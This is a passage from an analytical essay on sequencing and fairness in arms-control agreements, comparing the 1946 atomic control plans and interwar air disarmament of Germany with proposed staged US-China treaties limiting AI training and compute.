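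The board divided the schedule into steps that the plan required and steps that governments could negotiate. Control of uranium and thorium had to come first, because the Authority could do little without it. The date for handing over the American plants was negotiable. Whenever the Authority was ready to take over an activity, every country would have to share all its knowledge of that activity with the Authority. In the covering letter to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Acheson's committee listed at least four points at which information would be disclosed. The first disclosure would cover what delegates and legislators needed to judge whether the plan could work. Information about weapons could wait until the Authority was ready to do its own weapons research. The United States would have to stop making bombs at "some stage", and the committee left the timing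 to the president and Congress.

Baruch kept this outline but was more specific about other countries' obligations than about American ones. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he insisted that a survey of Soviet resources come first. Meanwhile, the United States would reveal only what the negotiators needed to understand the proposals, and would disclose more only after governments had ratified the treaty. The treaty would set the timing of every stage. But neither Baruch's speech nor the two American memoranda that followed it specified the stage at which the United States would give up its existing bombs.

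Gromyko's plan reversed the order. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months after the treaty took effect, which left too little time to recruit an inspectorate, let alone search a country the size of the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates acknowledged that nothing guaranteed a second agreement on control once the first had abolished the bombs.

The argument continued in 1947, when the Soviet delegation proposed amending UNAEC's first report to call for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons. The report used the word "disposal", which meant dismantling the bombs and using the nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes. The American delegate said the real issue was control of the fuel, since a state that had it could build new bombs. The Soviet delegate would not discuss control apart from destruction, and the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

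In October 1948 the Soviet Union offered to sign two conventions, one banning atomic weapons and one setting up international control, and to bring both into force at the same time. This was a concession, because Gromyko had earlier put the ban first. But even if both took effect on the same day, the ban would take three months to carry out and the control system would take years. The Soviet delegation also had not accepted the wider inspection that Western governments wanted, and the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan instead.

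| Plan | First steps | Later steps | End of the American bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | Open research laboratories | Exchange practical information, start inspection | Last stage |
| Cohen-Pasvolsky, December 1945 | As in Bush's plan | Stages may overlap | Late, but no strict order |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Survey and control uranium and thorium | Hand over plants and information as the Authority becomes ready | Left open |
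| Baruch, June 1946 | Survey raw materials, including Soviet ones | Hand over control in stages set by treaty | After safeguards work, no date |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | Ban atomic weapons | Agree on control | Within three months |
| Soviet offer, October 1948 | Ban and control take effect together | Build up the control system | At the start |

### Wallace's objection

Henry Wallace attacked the American schedule in a letter to Truman on 23 July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, while the United States had a stock of bombs, working bomb plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Washington was in effect asking Moscow to show both cards at once, he wrote, and would then decide whether to go on with the game. Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, asked instead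 for a treaty with "a definite sequence of events", under which the United States would commit itself to disclosing information and destroying its bombs at a fixed time or in return for specified actions by others.

Wallace wanted an accord even though he knew the Soviet Union might prefer to stall until it could match the United States, as Papers Past's *Wallace Again* reported when his letter became public in September. Truman demanded his resignation two days later, after a wider row over policy towards the Soviet Union. In October Baruch told reporters that Wallace's account of the plan was either "misinformation or complete distortion", according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had created the impasse.

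Baruch was right to say that the treaty would set the timetable, so the United States would not have been free to make up the later stages as it went along. But he had not proposed a timetable, and the Soviet government could hardly evaluate a promise to disarm at an unknown stage. Even a timetable in the treaty would not have solved the problem, because a country that has given up little has little to lose by breaking a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States could have read the survey of Soviet resources, found a reason to be dissatisfied and stopped the process while it still had its bombs and factories.

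### Why the United States wanted to go last

The American case for going last was stronger than Wallace allowed. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. If the Authority took over everything in one step, the Soviet Union would have the stronger forces. Acheson thought the early stages would show whether other countries were keeping their promises. He also expected crises with Moscow, perhaps over unrelated matters, that might end the plan before it was complete. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

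The two sides also faced different risks. If the Americans destroyed their bombs first and the Soviet Union then built one in secret, the Soviet Union would have an atomic monopoly. If the Soviet Union opened its mines first and the Americans then kept their bombs, the Soviet Union would be more exposed to an attack it already had reason to fear. An American could reasonably think the first outcome was worse, though a Soviet official probably would not.

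The board made the imbalance plain when it reassured Americans that the United States would be ahead if the plan broke down. All the working plants would still be in the United States during the transition, and the information released early would contain almost none of the know-how that came from running them. That argument might have persuaded the Senate, but it gave Moscow a reason to suspect that the Americans could tolerate a breakdown.

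The United States also had a reason to hurry. A policy paper in the State Department's records, written after the Moscow meeting of December 1945, warned that American pre-eminence "will wane with the passage of time" and called for action before other countries had atomic weapons. A promise to give up a monopoly is worth most while the monopoly looks secure. By insisting on going last, the United States risked making its offer after the Soviet Union had built its own bombs and no longer needed the deal.

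### What each side loses if the other quits

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the schedule. State A has bombs and factories worth 100 to it. State B has secrets about its mines and laboratories worth 20. Both regard the complete exchange as fair, so giving up half of A's assets is a fair return for half of B's. A loss is whatever a state has handed over beyond the share that its partner has matched. If A has given up a share *a* of its assets and B a share *b*, then

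A's loss if B quits = 100 × (*a* − *b*), when *a* is larger,

B's loss if A quits = 20 × (*b* − *a*), when *b* is larger,

and otherwise the loss is zero.

| Schedule | Situation when one side quits | A's loss if B quits | B's loss if A quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gives everything first | B has finished, A has not begun | 0 | 20 |
| A gives everything first | A has finished, B has not begun | 100 | 0 |
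| Both give half, then half again | Both have given half | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating tenths, B first | B is one step ahead | 0 | 2 |
| Alternating tenths, A first | A is one step ahead | 10 | 0 |

Baruch's schedule resembles the first row and Gromyko's the second. A's loss is 100 and B's is 20, but each is everything the state brought to the bargain. In the alternating schedules, the loss returns to zero as soon as the other side reciprocates, and the cycle repeats ten times.

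Simultaneous steps look perfect in the table only on the assumption that both sides deliver. If B only pretends to hand over its first half, A has lost 50 by the time A finds out. Simultaneous tenths would reduce that loss to 10. Small steps therefore also limit the damage from slow or unreliable inspection.

A half-sized first step can make the alternating schedule fairer. B gives up a twentieth, A gives up a tenth, and they keep alternating in tenths until B finishes with another twentieth. Each side is then ahead half of the time, and neither risks more than a twentieth of its assets, which is 5 for A and 1 for B.

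The last step is still a problem, because whichever side moves last gains by keeping its final instalment. If B goes first in the schedule of tenths, A could keep assets worth 10 at the end. To have a reason to hand them over, A would need a continuing benefit worth more than 10 from the finished agreement, such as access to the Authority's reactors. If A had to hand over everything in a single final step, the benefit would have to be worth more than 100.

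### What small steps cannot fix

The example unrealistically treats every tenth of an asset as equally valuable. Scrapping one of the nine or so American bombs of 1946 would have changed little, but scrapping the last would have ended the monopoly. The Soviet Union stood to lose most at the start, because the first good survey might have revealed its most important mines. If the first tenth of B's disclosures contains half of their value, B risks 10 on its first step instead of 2. Alternating steps of equal size would therefore still have required the Soviet Union to take most of its risk early and the United States late.

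Small steps also cannot make anyone forget what they have learned. Suppose that 30 of A's 100 consists of technical secrets and 70 of bombs and factories, while all of B's 20 consists of secrets. If the agreement collapses after both have given up half, A can rebuild its bombs and factories, at some cost, and permanently loses only 15 of its 100. B permanently loses 10 of its 20, a far larger share. The United States had a further advantage because its experienced engineers could have rebuilt a bomb plant faster than anyone else could have built a first one.

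Stages take time, and both sides may go on arming in the meantime. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, so the United States would have had more to give up each year. The Soviet Union was meanwhile approaching its first test. Wu thinks it probably saw an advantage in delay and that progress on its own bomb may have hardened its position. Stimson's mutual halt would have dealt with this problem only if each side could have confirmed that the other had stopped.

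### Phased agreements on AI

Proposals to approach an AI treaty gradually face the same problem as the atomic planners. In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe how the United States and China might reach such a treaty in six stages. They present this as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation, so it is less detailed than the treaty.

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments begin tracking chips, make limited declarations and fund research on verification.
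2. They set up secure communication channels and notify each other before large training runs. Once a year they confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems, including what the systems can do, what hardware they run on, and where the data centres are.
3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test methods for checking compliance.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the halt to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
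6. Governments apply the results and allow its development.

The United States and China have taken a few steps of this kind. The incident channel announced in September 2026 belongs roughly to the second stage, though the two governments have not exchanged the disclosures that would go with it.

As in Baruch's plan, states would provide information early and accept limits late. Unlike in that plan, both countries would disclose the same things at the same time, but the same disclosure may hurt one country more than the other. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. An honest declaration of hardware would reveal the actual number and might help the United States stop further shipments. The American lead depends partly on algorithms and model weights, which the annual disclosures would leave out. If the United States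 quit after the second stage, it would keep what it had learned about China's chips without having limited its own training.

China would also learn things such as the capacity of American sites and the purpose of the systems there, but many of the largest American data centres are already public knowledge. A Chinese official could therefore repeat Wallace's complaint about the two cards, with chips in place of uranium. The governments could reduce the problem by pairing each round of disclosures with a temporary limit on training, so that both had something to lose if either withdrew.

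The logic is clearer within the fourth stage, where Scher and colleagues would register the largest clusters of chips first because these could be used to break the rules fastest. The table uses the chips' theoretical peak speed.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
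| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | About 2 years | Year 2 |

Owners would have to register all but the very largest clusters at about the time each could first finish a forbidden run, or slightly before. The largest could finish one on the treaty's first day, so inspectors would need to know about them before it took effect. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to gather intelligence and share information in advance. Ordering the steps this way is better than Baruch's approach because the order depends on how quickly each asset becomes dangerous, and the same rule applies to every owner.

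### Which AI concessions can be undone

A training run is easy to pause because the developer can save the partly trained weights, switch the chips to other work, and resume later from the same point. A pause is therefore a concession that the owner can withdraw, like the bars of bomb material that Bush and Groves proposed. Moving chips into a monitored building in the owner's own country is also fairly easy to undo if the owner keeps possession of them, but destroying them is hard to undo.

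Some disclosures are harder to reverse than others. If an agreement collapses, a government that has revealed where its chips are can move them, at considerable expense, but it cannot easily move a large data centre with its power supply. It cannot take back a new training method once a rival's engineers understand it, or model weights once they have been copied, though the weights lose value as better models appear. A sensible schedule would therefore start with pauses and monitored storage, and leave disclosures of methods until last or avoid them altogether.

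A concession that is easy to undo gives the rival little security. The United States would have needed time to turn stored bars into bombs, which would have given the Soviet Union some warning. A developer, by contrast, might restart a paused training run within hours. Inspectors could lengthen the warning by sealing the cables between groups of chips, so that nobody could restart training without visibly breaking the seals.

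Scher and colleagues also try to deter breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement in order to race for the capability it forbids. A government would have to give twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During that year it would have to transfer its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a location approved by the treaty's council, or make them permanently inoperable. Other countries could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. If these rules worked, a government that quit would lose its own computing power as well as the benefits of the agreement. But a government willing to break the treaty might ignore the exit rules, and Scher and colleagues concede that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

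Firmer alternatives include switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's monitored clusters, and chips that would need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Either device would affect a government's decision to stay or quit at every stage after it was installed, because a government that quit could no longer keep its full computing power. It would also let a rival turn off data centres that hospitals and banks use, so both governments would probably need to trust each other a great deal before installing it.

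### Whether there is time for stages

In a 2026 report on AI systems that do AI research, IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes preparing first and imposing limits only if necessary. Governments would define in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If developers crossed one of these thresholds, governments would encourage them to move computing power and staff into safety work or practical applications. Before then, American agencies and companies would develop verification tools and build a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully check. The United States and China would use their new dialogue to draft common guidelines and discuss which verification tools they might use and where.

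The advantage of this order is that neither country has to reveal or stop anything important at the start. But they would have to keep the promise at the worst moment, when one country's developers had just automated much of their research and had the most to gain from continuing. Thresholds would help only if both governments could tell when someone had crossed one and had the verification tools ready by then.

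IFP also wants the United States to extend its lead from about eight months, by its estimate, to more than two years, mainly through tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment. It argues that a longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down and American negotiators more leverage. That is plausible, but Chinese officials would see their rival strengthening its position before asking for concessions, much as Soviet officials did when the United States kept making bombs in 1946. They would also have less reason to declare their chips to a government trying to reduce their supply.

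Diplomacy may be too slow for a long sequence of steps in any case. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) expects the US-China dialogue to take at least one to two years to produce results, and expects those results to be technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty. One reason is that few officials in either country have both authority and an understanding of advanced models. An earlier dialogue began in Geneva in 2024 but did not continue after the next change of American president, and a six-stage process would probably have to last through several such changes.

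Bush and Conant expected the American atomic lead to last three or four years, which left some room for a gradual plan. An eight-month lead in AI could disappear before the first two stages ended. The technology would also change during the talks. IFP cites an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. METR, the research group behind that estimate, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026. At the newer rate, the length would grow about a hundredfold in two years, and limits drafted at the start of the talks would have been written for much weaker systems than those in use at the end.

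Governments could shorten the process by starting with a brief mutual pause in the largest training runs and renewing it each month while they built better verification. This would combine Stimson's halt with the small steps in the example. A country that was cheated would lose time it could not get back. If the United States paused for a month while China secretly continued, an eight-month lead would shrink to about seven, and the United States could then resume. But the loss would stay this small only if someone detected the cheating quickly. If it took four months to discover a secret run, the United States would have renewed the pause three times and lost half its lead.

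## Equal obligations between unequal powers

Two governments can agree on a schedule that never exposes either to a large loss and still disagree about how much each should give up in total. They can set the same limit for every country, such as 500 aircraft, or take the same share from each, such as half of its air force. Or one side can give up more and receive something else in return. Each government will tend to prefer the method that leaves it strongest, and it can usually defend that method as the fair one.

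They also have to choose what to count. Lord Davies wanted his international police force to cover armies and navies as well as aircraft. Holman explains that Davies did not want one country to give up a large navy while another kept a large army.

### Disarming Germany in the air

The Treaty of Versailles imposed unequal obligations on Germany and the victors. It forbade Germany to have military or naval air forces and gave the German government three months to hand over its military aircraft, engines, airships and bombs, while the victors kept their own air forces. According to *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*, in the U.S. State Department's annotated edition of the treaty, the victors agreed in September 1919 to divide most of the surrendered equipment, with 30% each going to France and Britain, 15% each to the United States and Italy, and 5% each to Japan and Belgium. They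 eventually scrapped nearly all the aeroplanes.

The Allies did not present this arrangement as permanent. In the preamble to the military clauses, reproduced in Harvard Law School's *Versailles Treaty, Part V*, the stated purpose of German disarmament is to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". German delegates had sought a firmer promise. According to the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, they offered to abolish conscription if other states did so within two years and the League admitted Germany immediately as an equal. The Allies replied that German disarmament was one of the "first steps" towards a general reduction, but that Germany had forced the growth of armaments and had to disarm first, without conditions. The treaty therefore set exact limits and deadlines only for Germany.

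The Allied air inspectors had rights that no great power would have granted voluntarily. The U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* explains that they could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, and that the German government had to supply documents and labour and pay their costs. The inspectors inventoried aircraft, inspected aircraft and engine factories, visited airfields and obtained a list of everyone in the German air services. By 5 February 1922 Germany had surrendered 14,731 aeroplanes, of which the inspectors had destroyed 14,260, according to Hansard (1922), the record of British parliamentary debates. The main commission left in March 1922, but a smaller Committee of Guarantee stayed until August 1926 to make sure Germany did not turn civil aviation to military use.

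German owners hid some aircraft, engines and machinery, according to The World War II Multimedia Database, and exporters illegally sold material abroad. But Germany did more to preserve its air power by keeping trained people. The army retained a small group of experienced flying officers, and from 1925 to 1933 it ran a secret flying school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no authority. The army trained more than a hundred fighter pilots and tested new aircraft there.

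When the Committee of Guarantee left, a new agreement allowed no more than 36 German soldiers and sailors to hold pilot's licences over the next six years. Germany also had to keep lists of its factories, pilots and flying clubs for the League, which had the right to investigate but never did. Even so, the hundred or so pilots Germany trained in secret fell far short of an air force. The ban kept German air power very small for more than a decade, and most of the rearmament came after Hitler took office in January 1933.

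### Equality and security at Geneva

By 1932 Germany could point out that it had disarmed and the other powers had not. It demanded that they either disarm to its level or let it rearm. France worried that equal forces would leave it at a disadvantage in a war. Germany had about 65 million people to France's 41 million, and more heavy industry, so it could expand its forces faster if an agreement collapsed.

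Strategists called this capacity war potential. Maiolo and Robson argue in *The League of Nations* that the victors deliberately kept it out of the disarmament talks, and that arms control between the wars served to preserve their lead. They cite the 1922 Washington naval treaty, which fixed the battleship and aircraft-carrier tonnage of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The argument fits the victors well as a group, since together they controlled most of the world's raw materials and shipping, but it fits France less well, because France could not count on Britain or the United States to fight beside it and had reason to fear German industry.

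The French plan of November 1932, published by the League of Nations, offered "progressive equalisation" of military status but ruled out rearmament. On 11 December the main powers promised Germany "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". This ended Germany's boycott of the disarmament conference, but Germany could still cite the promise of equality and France the promise of security.

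MacDonald's draft of March 1933 turned the promise into numerical limits. The table shows some of them, from the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933).

| Country | Soldiers at home | Soldiers including overseas | Military aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 200,000 | 200,000 | None |
| France | 200,000 | 400,000 | 500 |
| Italy | 200,000 | 250,000 | 500 |
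| Poland | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200 |
| Soviet Union | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500 |

Germany would have doubled its army and matched the French army in Europe. It would still have been allowed no air force, its legal position on 1 January 1933, while Denmark could have had fifty aeroplanes. The convention would have replaced the Versailles limits and lasted five years, so Germany would have been consenting to a temporary but very visible inequality.

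The last offer, in October 1933, had a slower timetable. U.S. Naval Institute's *Germany Quits League and Arms Conference* describes a plan with two four-year periods. In the first, the continental armies would become short-service militias and an international system of supervision would begin. If supervision worked, the powers would make real reductions in the second period, and Germany might have full equality at the end of it. France, which had collected evidence that Germany was already breaking the Versailles limits, wanted the trial period first.

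In a telegram of 8 October 1933, *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)*, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, complained that Germany was stressing equality and ignoring security. He accepted eventual equality, but only if the other countries reduced their arms. Six days later Germany left the disarmament conference. The German foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, blamed the heavily armed states for refusing to meet their obligation to disarm, according to the newspaper report *Still Room for Hope*.

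The complaint was partly justified, since Germany had waited fourteen years and the new offer asked it to wait up to eight more. It was also convenient for Hitler, who had told his cabinet in February that rearmament came first. After the withdrawal, an American dispatch in the State Department's records reported that Germany did seem to intend to rearm. Better terms would probably not have satisfied Hitler in 1933, but they might have deprived him of a popular grievance if they had been offered to his predecessors a few years earlier.

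### Bombing for "police" purposes

MacDonald's draft would have banned bombing except in "outlying regions." Britain wanted this exemption so that the RAF could keep bombing rebellious villages and tribes in places such as Iraq and Aden. Any signatory could in principle claim it, but Germany had lost its colonies in 1919 and had no outlying regions to police.

The exemption caused an uproar at Geneva in May 1933. The New Zealand Herald's *Aerial Bombing* (1933) reported that one critic asked sarcastically why remote regions should enjoy this fruit of civilisation when places nearer the capital did not. The American delegate, Hugh Wilson, said the ban had to be "absolute, unqualified and universal", because any exception would weaken the growing belief that bombing was a crime. Wellington Koo, representing China, described what foreign air raids had done to his country.

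Anthony Eden replied for Britain that bombing made it unnecessary to send large numbers of troops, which would have caused more casualties, and that a warning was usually enough. He offered to name the regions. In the House of Commons that June, Captain Harold Balfour said that aircraft were the only economical way to meet Britain's treaty obligations in certain territories and that ground warfare would kill more people (Hansard, 1933).

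Naming the regions would have made abuse easier to detect, but the aircraft could have flown elsewhere in a crisis, and the people in those regions had no say. Other British motives made the exemption look worse. Scovill, in a thesis on the RAF and disarmament, finds that RAF leaders thought Britain had already disarmed and hoped to gain relative strength when France and other air powers cut their forces. An AI treaty with an exemption for "national security" would have the same weakness, because every country could claim the exemption and the countries with the most advanced military AI would benefit most.

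### Spreading the atomic plants

In 1946, Lilienthal's board tried to make a breakdown of the agreement equally bad for every country. It proposed spreading the Atomic Development Authority's mines, reactors and separation plants across several countries to create what it called a "strategic balance among nations". If the Authority collapsed, or one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize the plants on theirs. No government would then be far ahead, so none would gain much by wrecking the agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the board hoped this would make states less afraid to join.

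The idea was sound for a distant future in which the plants existed and nobody had bombs. In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, which would keep operating them until the Authority was ready. Even with wartime urgency, the Americans had needed about two years to build the Hanford reactors and produce useful amounts of plutonium. The Soviet Union would have had no comparable plant during the early years, when it had most reason to worry about a breakdown.

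The existing American bombs would have upset the balance even after the plants were ready. Suppose the United States still had nine bombs when the plan collapsed, and each side's plants could then make material for one bomb a month. If both sides could turn that material into bombs immediately, the United States would have 15 bombs after six months and the Soviet Union 6. After three years the totals would be 45 and 36, which is close to equal. But if Soviet engineers needed a year to learn how to make a bomb, the United States would have 21 after that year and the Soviet Union none. The plants, meant as insurance against a collapse, would then come into use too late to protect the Soviet Union during the most dangerous period.

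International staff could have reduced the gap in know-how, because Soviet scientists would have worked alongside Americans in the Authority's plants and laboratories. But Americans might reasonably have objected to helping the Authority build a plant and train staff that the Soviet Union would still have if the plan failed after ten years. For Moscow to find the insurance credible, Washington would have had to give up its bombs before the Authority's plants spread, or at least at the same time. The American plans contained no such commitment.

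### What the United States and China each have

The AI race is less one-sided than the atomic race was in 1946, because China already makes advanced models, but the United States has more computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that it had about 75% of the computing power in the AI clusters Epoch could identify, and China about 15%. These figures are incomplete and somewhat old, but they give a sense of the gap. American companies also design the best AI chips, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Chinese firms make their own chips, but they cannot buy the most advanced Dutch machines for printing circuits.

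China has other advantages. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, trains many of the world's AI researchers and processes most of the rare earths that electronics manufacturers need. Its companies' AI models are close behind American ones. IFP estimates that the United States leads by eight months, and if that is about right, the gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips.

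Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release the weights of many of their strongest models, whereas the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret. A ban on publishing weights would apply equally to both countries but would hurt Chinese companies more, because they use free models to win users abroad. Countries without a major developer would lose a source of models that nobody can take away once they are downloaded.

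Most countries have neither advanced chips nor advanced models. Oxford researchers counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025. A few others, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, have weaker models than the two AI powers but make equipment, memory or chips that both need.

### Three possible bargains

A rough illustration based on the Epoch AI estimate gives the United States 75 units of computing power, China 15, and all other countries combined 10. The last row of the table assumes that China stops expanding and in return rents 20 units from the United States for approved work.

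| Terms | Units the US can use | Units China can use | Ratio | Who gains from a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 | |
| Equal ceiling of 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | China and smaller countries |
| Everyone cuts by half | 37.5 | 7.5 | 5 to 1 | The United States |
| Restraint in exchange for access | 55 | 35 | About 1.6 to 1 | The US as owner, China while supply lasts |

An equal ceiling requires the leader to give up the most. Here the United States gives up 65 units and China gives up 5. MacDonald's draft set an equal ceiling of 500 aeroplanes for each of the six strongest air powers.

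A ceiling on individual training runs, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is gentler. The United States would have the same limit of 10²⁴ operations as everyone else but would keep more chips for serving users. It would also keep its best existing models, and its developers might get more out of each operation. If methods improve threefold a year and better methods account for the whole eight-month lead, the advantage is

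3^(8/12) ≈ 2.1.

A legal American run would then achieve about as much as a Chinese run twice its size. China would gain assurance that the gap in training would stop growing. A small country could reach the permitted maximum fairly cheaply, because the roughly 320 H100s needed to finish a run of that size in ninety days would have cost about $10 million in 2025.

Proportional cuts favour the leader because they preserve the ratio between the two sides. They can also create a monopoly. Suppose a country needs 10 units to build a dangerous model, and both the United States and China have enough. After each gives up half, only the United States might still be able to build one. Proportional cuts also require both governments to agree on how much each has at the start, which is difficult when nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. With an equal ceiling, inspectors only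 need to establish that nobody is above it.

Whether China would lose from a freeze at 5 to 1 depends on what would happen without one. China would lose a great deal if its chipmakers were about to narrow the gap to 2 to 1, but it would gain if export controls were about to widen the gap to 10 to 1. Maiolo and Robson make a similar point about the naval ratios, which allowed Japan and Italy more tonnage than they could have sustained in a competition. Even so, Japan resented its lower ratio, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

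Under the third bargain, the weaker side receives something useful in return for restraint, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have leased reactor fuel. An AI version could offer computing time, medical tools, or access to strong models that remain on the supplier's machines. But the supplier could stop at any time, and China would be back to 15 units. Chinese officials have seen Washington restrict chip sales and the renting of chips overseas, so they would probably put little trust in such a promise.

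The United States could make the offer more credible by delivering chips to monitored sites in China. Washington might refuse, because China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. Publishing model weights has the same drawback to a greater degree, because nobody can withdraw them. Benefits that the supplier can cut off are weak compensation, but making them irrevocable may give the recipient the capability that the agreement was supposed to limit. Vaccines and better crop varieties avoid much of this problem, because a country can use them without having the model that helped create them.

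### Why a leader might refuse parity

Supporters of a strong American lead can object that the United States has no reason to accept equality with a country it expects to beat. The objection is correct if winning is all that matters. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to either country, losing is worth 20, and equal standing is worth 60. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth

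0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84

to it, and 36 to China. Parity would cost the United States 24. Any agreement divides the same total of 120, so one side can gain only at the other's expense.

A danger to both countries changes this. Let *d* be the probability that the race ends in a disaster worth zero to both, and suppose an agreement would remove that danger. The United States prefers parity if

60 > 84 × (1 − *d*),

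which requires *d* to be above about 29%. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller will refuse. But it might accept unequal terms. At *d* = 10%, racing is worth 75.6 to the United States and 32.4 to China. An agreement worth 80 to the United States and 40 to China is better for both.

This suggests that insisting on strict equality could prevent a useful agreement, and that optimism can prevent one too. If Chinese officials believe their own chance of winning is 40%, they value the race at 46.8, even with the 10% danger. The two governments would then want at least 122.4 between them from a total of 120, so no division would satisfy both. Officials who expect their side to catch up soon, or to pull further ahead, have good reason to wait for better terms.

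The example leaves out resentment, which mattered in Germany. An unequal agreement may be better than a race when both sides sign it but become intolerable ten years later. MacDonald's draft addressed this with a five-year term, after which the powers would negotiate again. An AI agreement could likewise set dates for reviewing unequal limits and state what the weaker country must do to have them raised, a commitment the Allies did not make to Germany in 1919.

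### Terms for other countries

An agreement that satisfied only the United States and China could still fail. The League tried and failed to extend the naval ratios to smaller countries at a conference in Rome in 1924. Maiolo and Robson write that the failure did not much trouble the great powers, because small fleets were no match for large ones. Small countries matter more to an AI agreement, since a few hundred chips might be enough to break a strict limit on training.

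Scher and colleagues' draft gives only the United States and China a veto, so other countries would be accepting rules that two rivals could tighten together. A government without a large AI industry might object more to having so little say than to the limits themselves. It would have more reason to join if the agreement guaranteed it a minimum supply of computing time, or access to approved models, from several suppliers, so that no single government could cut it off. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could demand more, because tracking new chips would require their cooperation.

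## Punishing violations

No inspector had to uncover Germany's forbidden air force, because Germany revealed it in March 1935. The other powers still did very little about the violation. The League Council condemned German rearmament in April, but in June Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a much larger fleet than the Treaty of Versailles did. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* mentions the agreement as a case in which governments agreed to control armaments by letting them grow.

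The League's Covenant provided for joint military action against an aggressor, but each member could decide whether to take part. Holman notes that the members never used the provision. Supporters of the League had seen this weakness long before 1935. They proposed an international air force as a remedy, because they expected a war to open with sudden air raids and thought only aircraft could react in time.

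### An air force to enforce the law

In an early proposal in 1922, Lord Robert Cecil, a Conservative politician who had helped to create the League of Nations, suggested that members set aside part of their national air forces, ready to "crush anyone who ventured on a sudden air attack". The plan would have needed no new organisation and little money. But the squadrons would still have answered to their own governments, so an aggressor could hope that some governments would not send theirs.

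In 1927 Philip Noel Baker proposed keeping the national squadrons but adding a network of bases and depots in threatened countries, because a squadron that flies to a neighbour's defence needs fuel, spare parts and bombs when it lands. The same year William McDougall, a psychologist who studied crowds, went further and proposed that states disband their air forces and that an international force replace them. While a court considered a dispute, the force would act against any state that broke the peace. McDougall thought a fairly small force would be enough, because resistance would be hopeless if nobody else had an air force.

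Lord Davies's book of 1930 became the standard work on the subject. His five principles gave the League sole command of the force, included armies and navies in it, and limited protection to the states that contributed to it. They also barred the force from intervening in members' domestic affairs. This reassured governments that the League would not overthrow them, but it is hard to reconcile with arms control, because a secret bomber factory is on a country's own territory. A treaty would have had to state that such a factory was an international matter. The force also had to be stronger than any possible enemy, which would have been expensive because Davies counted countries outside the League, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

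### Who orders the bombing, and who carries it out

The editor Jonathan Griffin and his committee proposed that a two-thirds majority of the states in the disarmament agreement could order the world's airliners into military service against an aggressor. No state at war, whether accused or not, would have had a vote. But dozens of governments would have had to decide within days, perhaps hours, and a little over a third of them could have blocked the order.

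The campaigners also disagreed about what the force should do. In Noel Baker's 1934 scheme, its fighters would shoot down converted airliners and destroy the airfields they came from. If the aggressor kept bombing cities, he expected the League to send other countries' civil aircraft to bomb the aggressor's cities, escorted by the international fighters. Philip Mumford, a former RAF officer, thought a defensive force would inevitably be drawn into attacking military targets, but he ruled out attacks on civilians. L.E.O. Charlton did not rule them out, and imagined the force answering an Italian attack on Egypt by bombing Italy's ports and dams until civilian panic ended the war.

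The pacifist Helena Swanwick objected that a surprise attack would be over before the force arrived, so the force could only devastate the aggressor's country. She also thought the threat of punishment might start a war, because a government that expected the League to rule against it would have a reason to strike first. Noel Baker's fighters partly avoid the first objection but not the second.

Any such operation would also have required some airmen to attack their own countries. A government would have found it harder to recall mixed crews than national contingents, but Aldous Huxley wrote in 1937 that it was inconceivable that French and Germans, or Americans and Japanese, would serve together in such a force.

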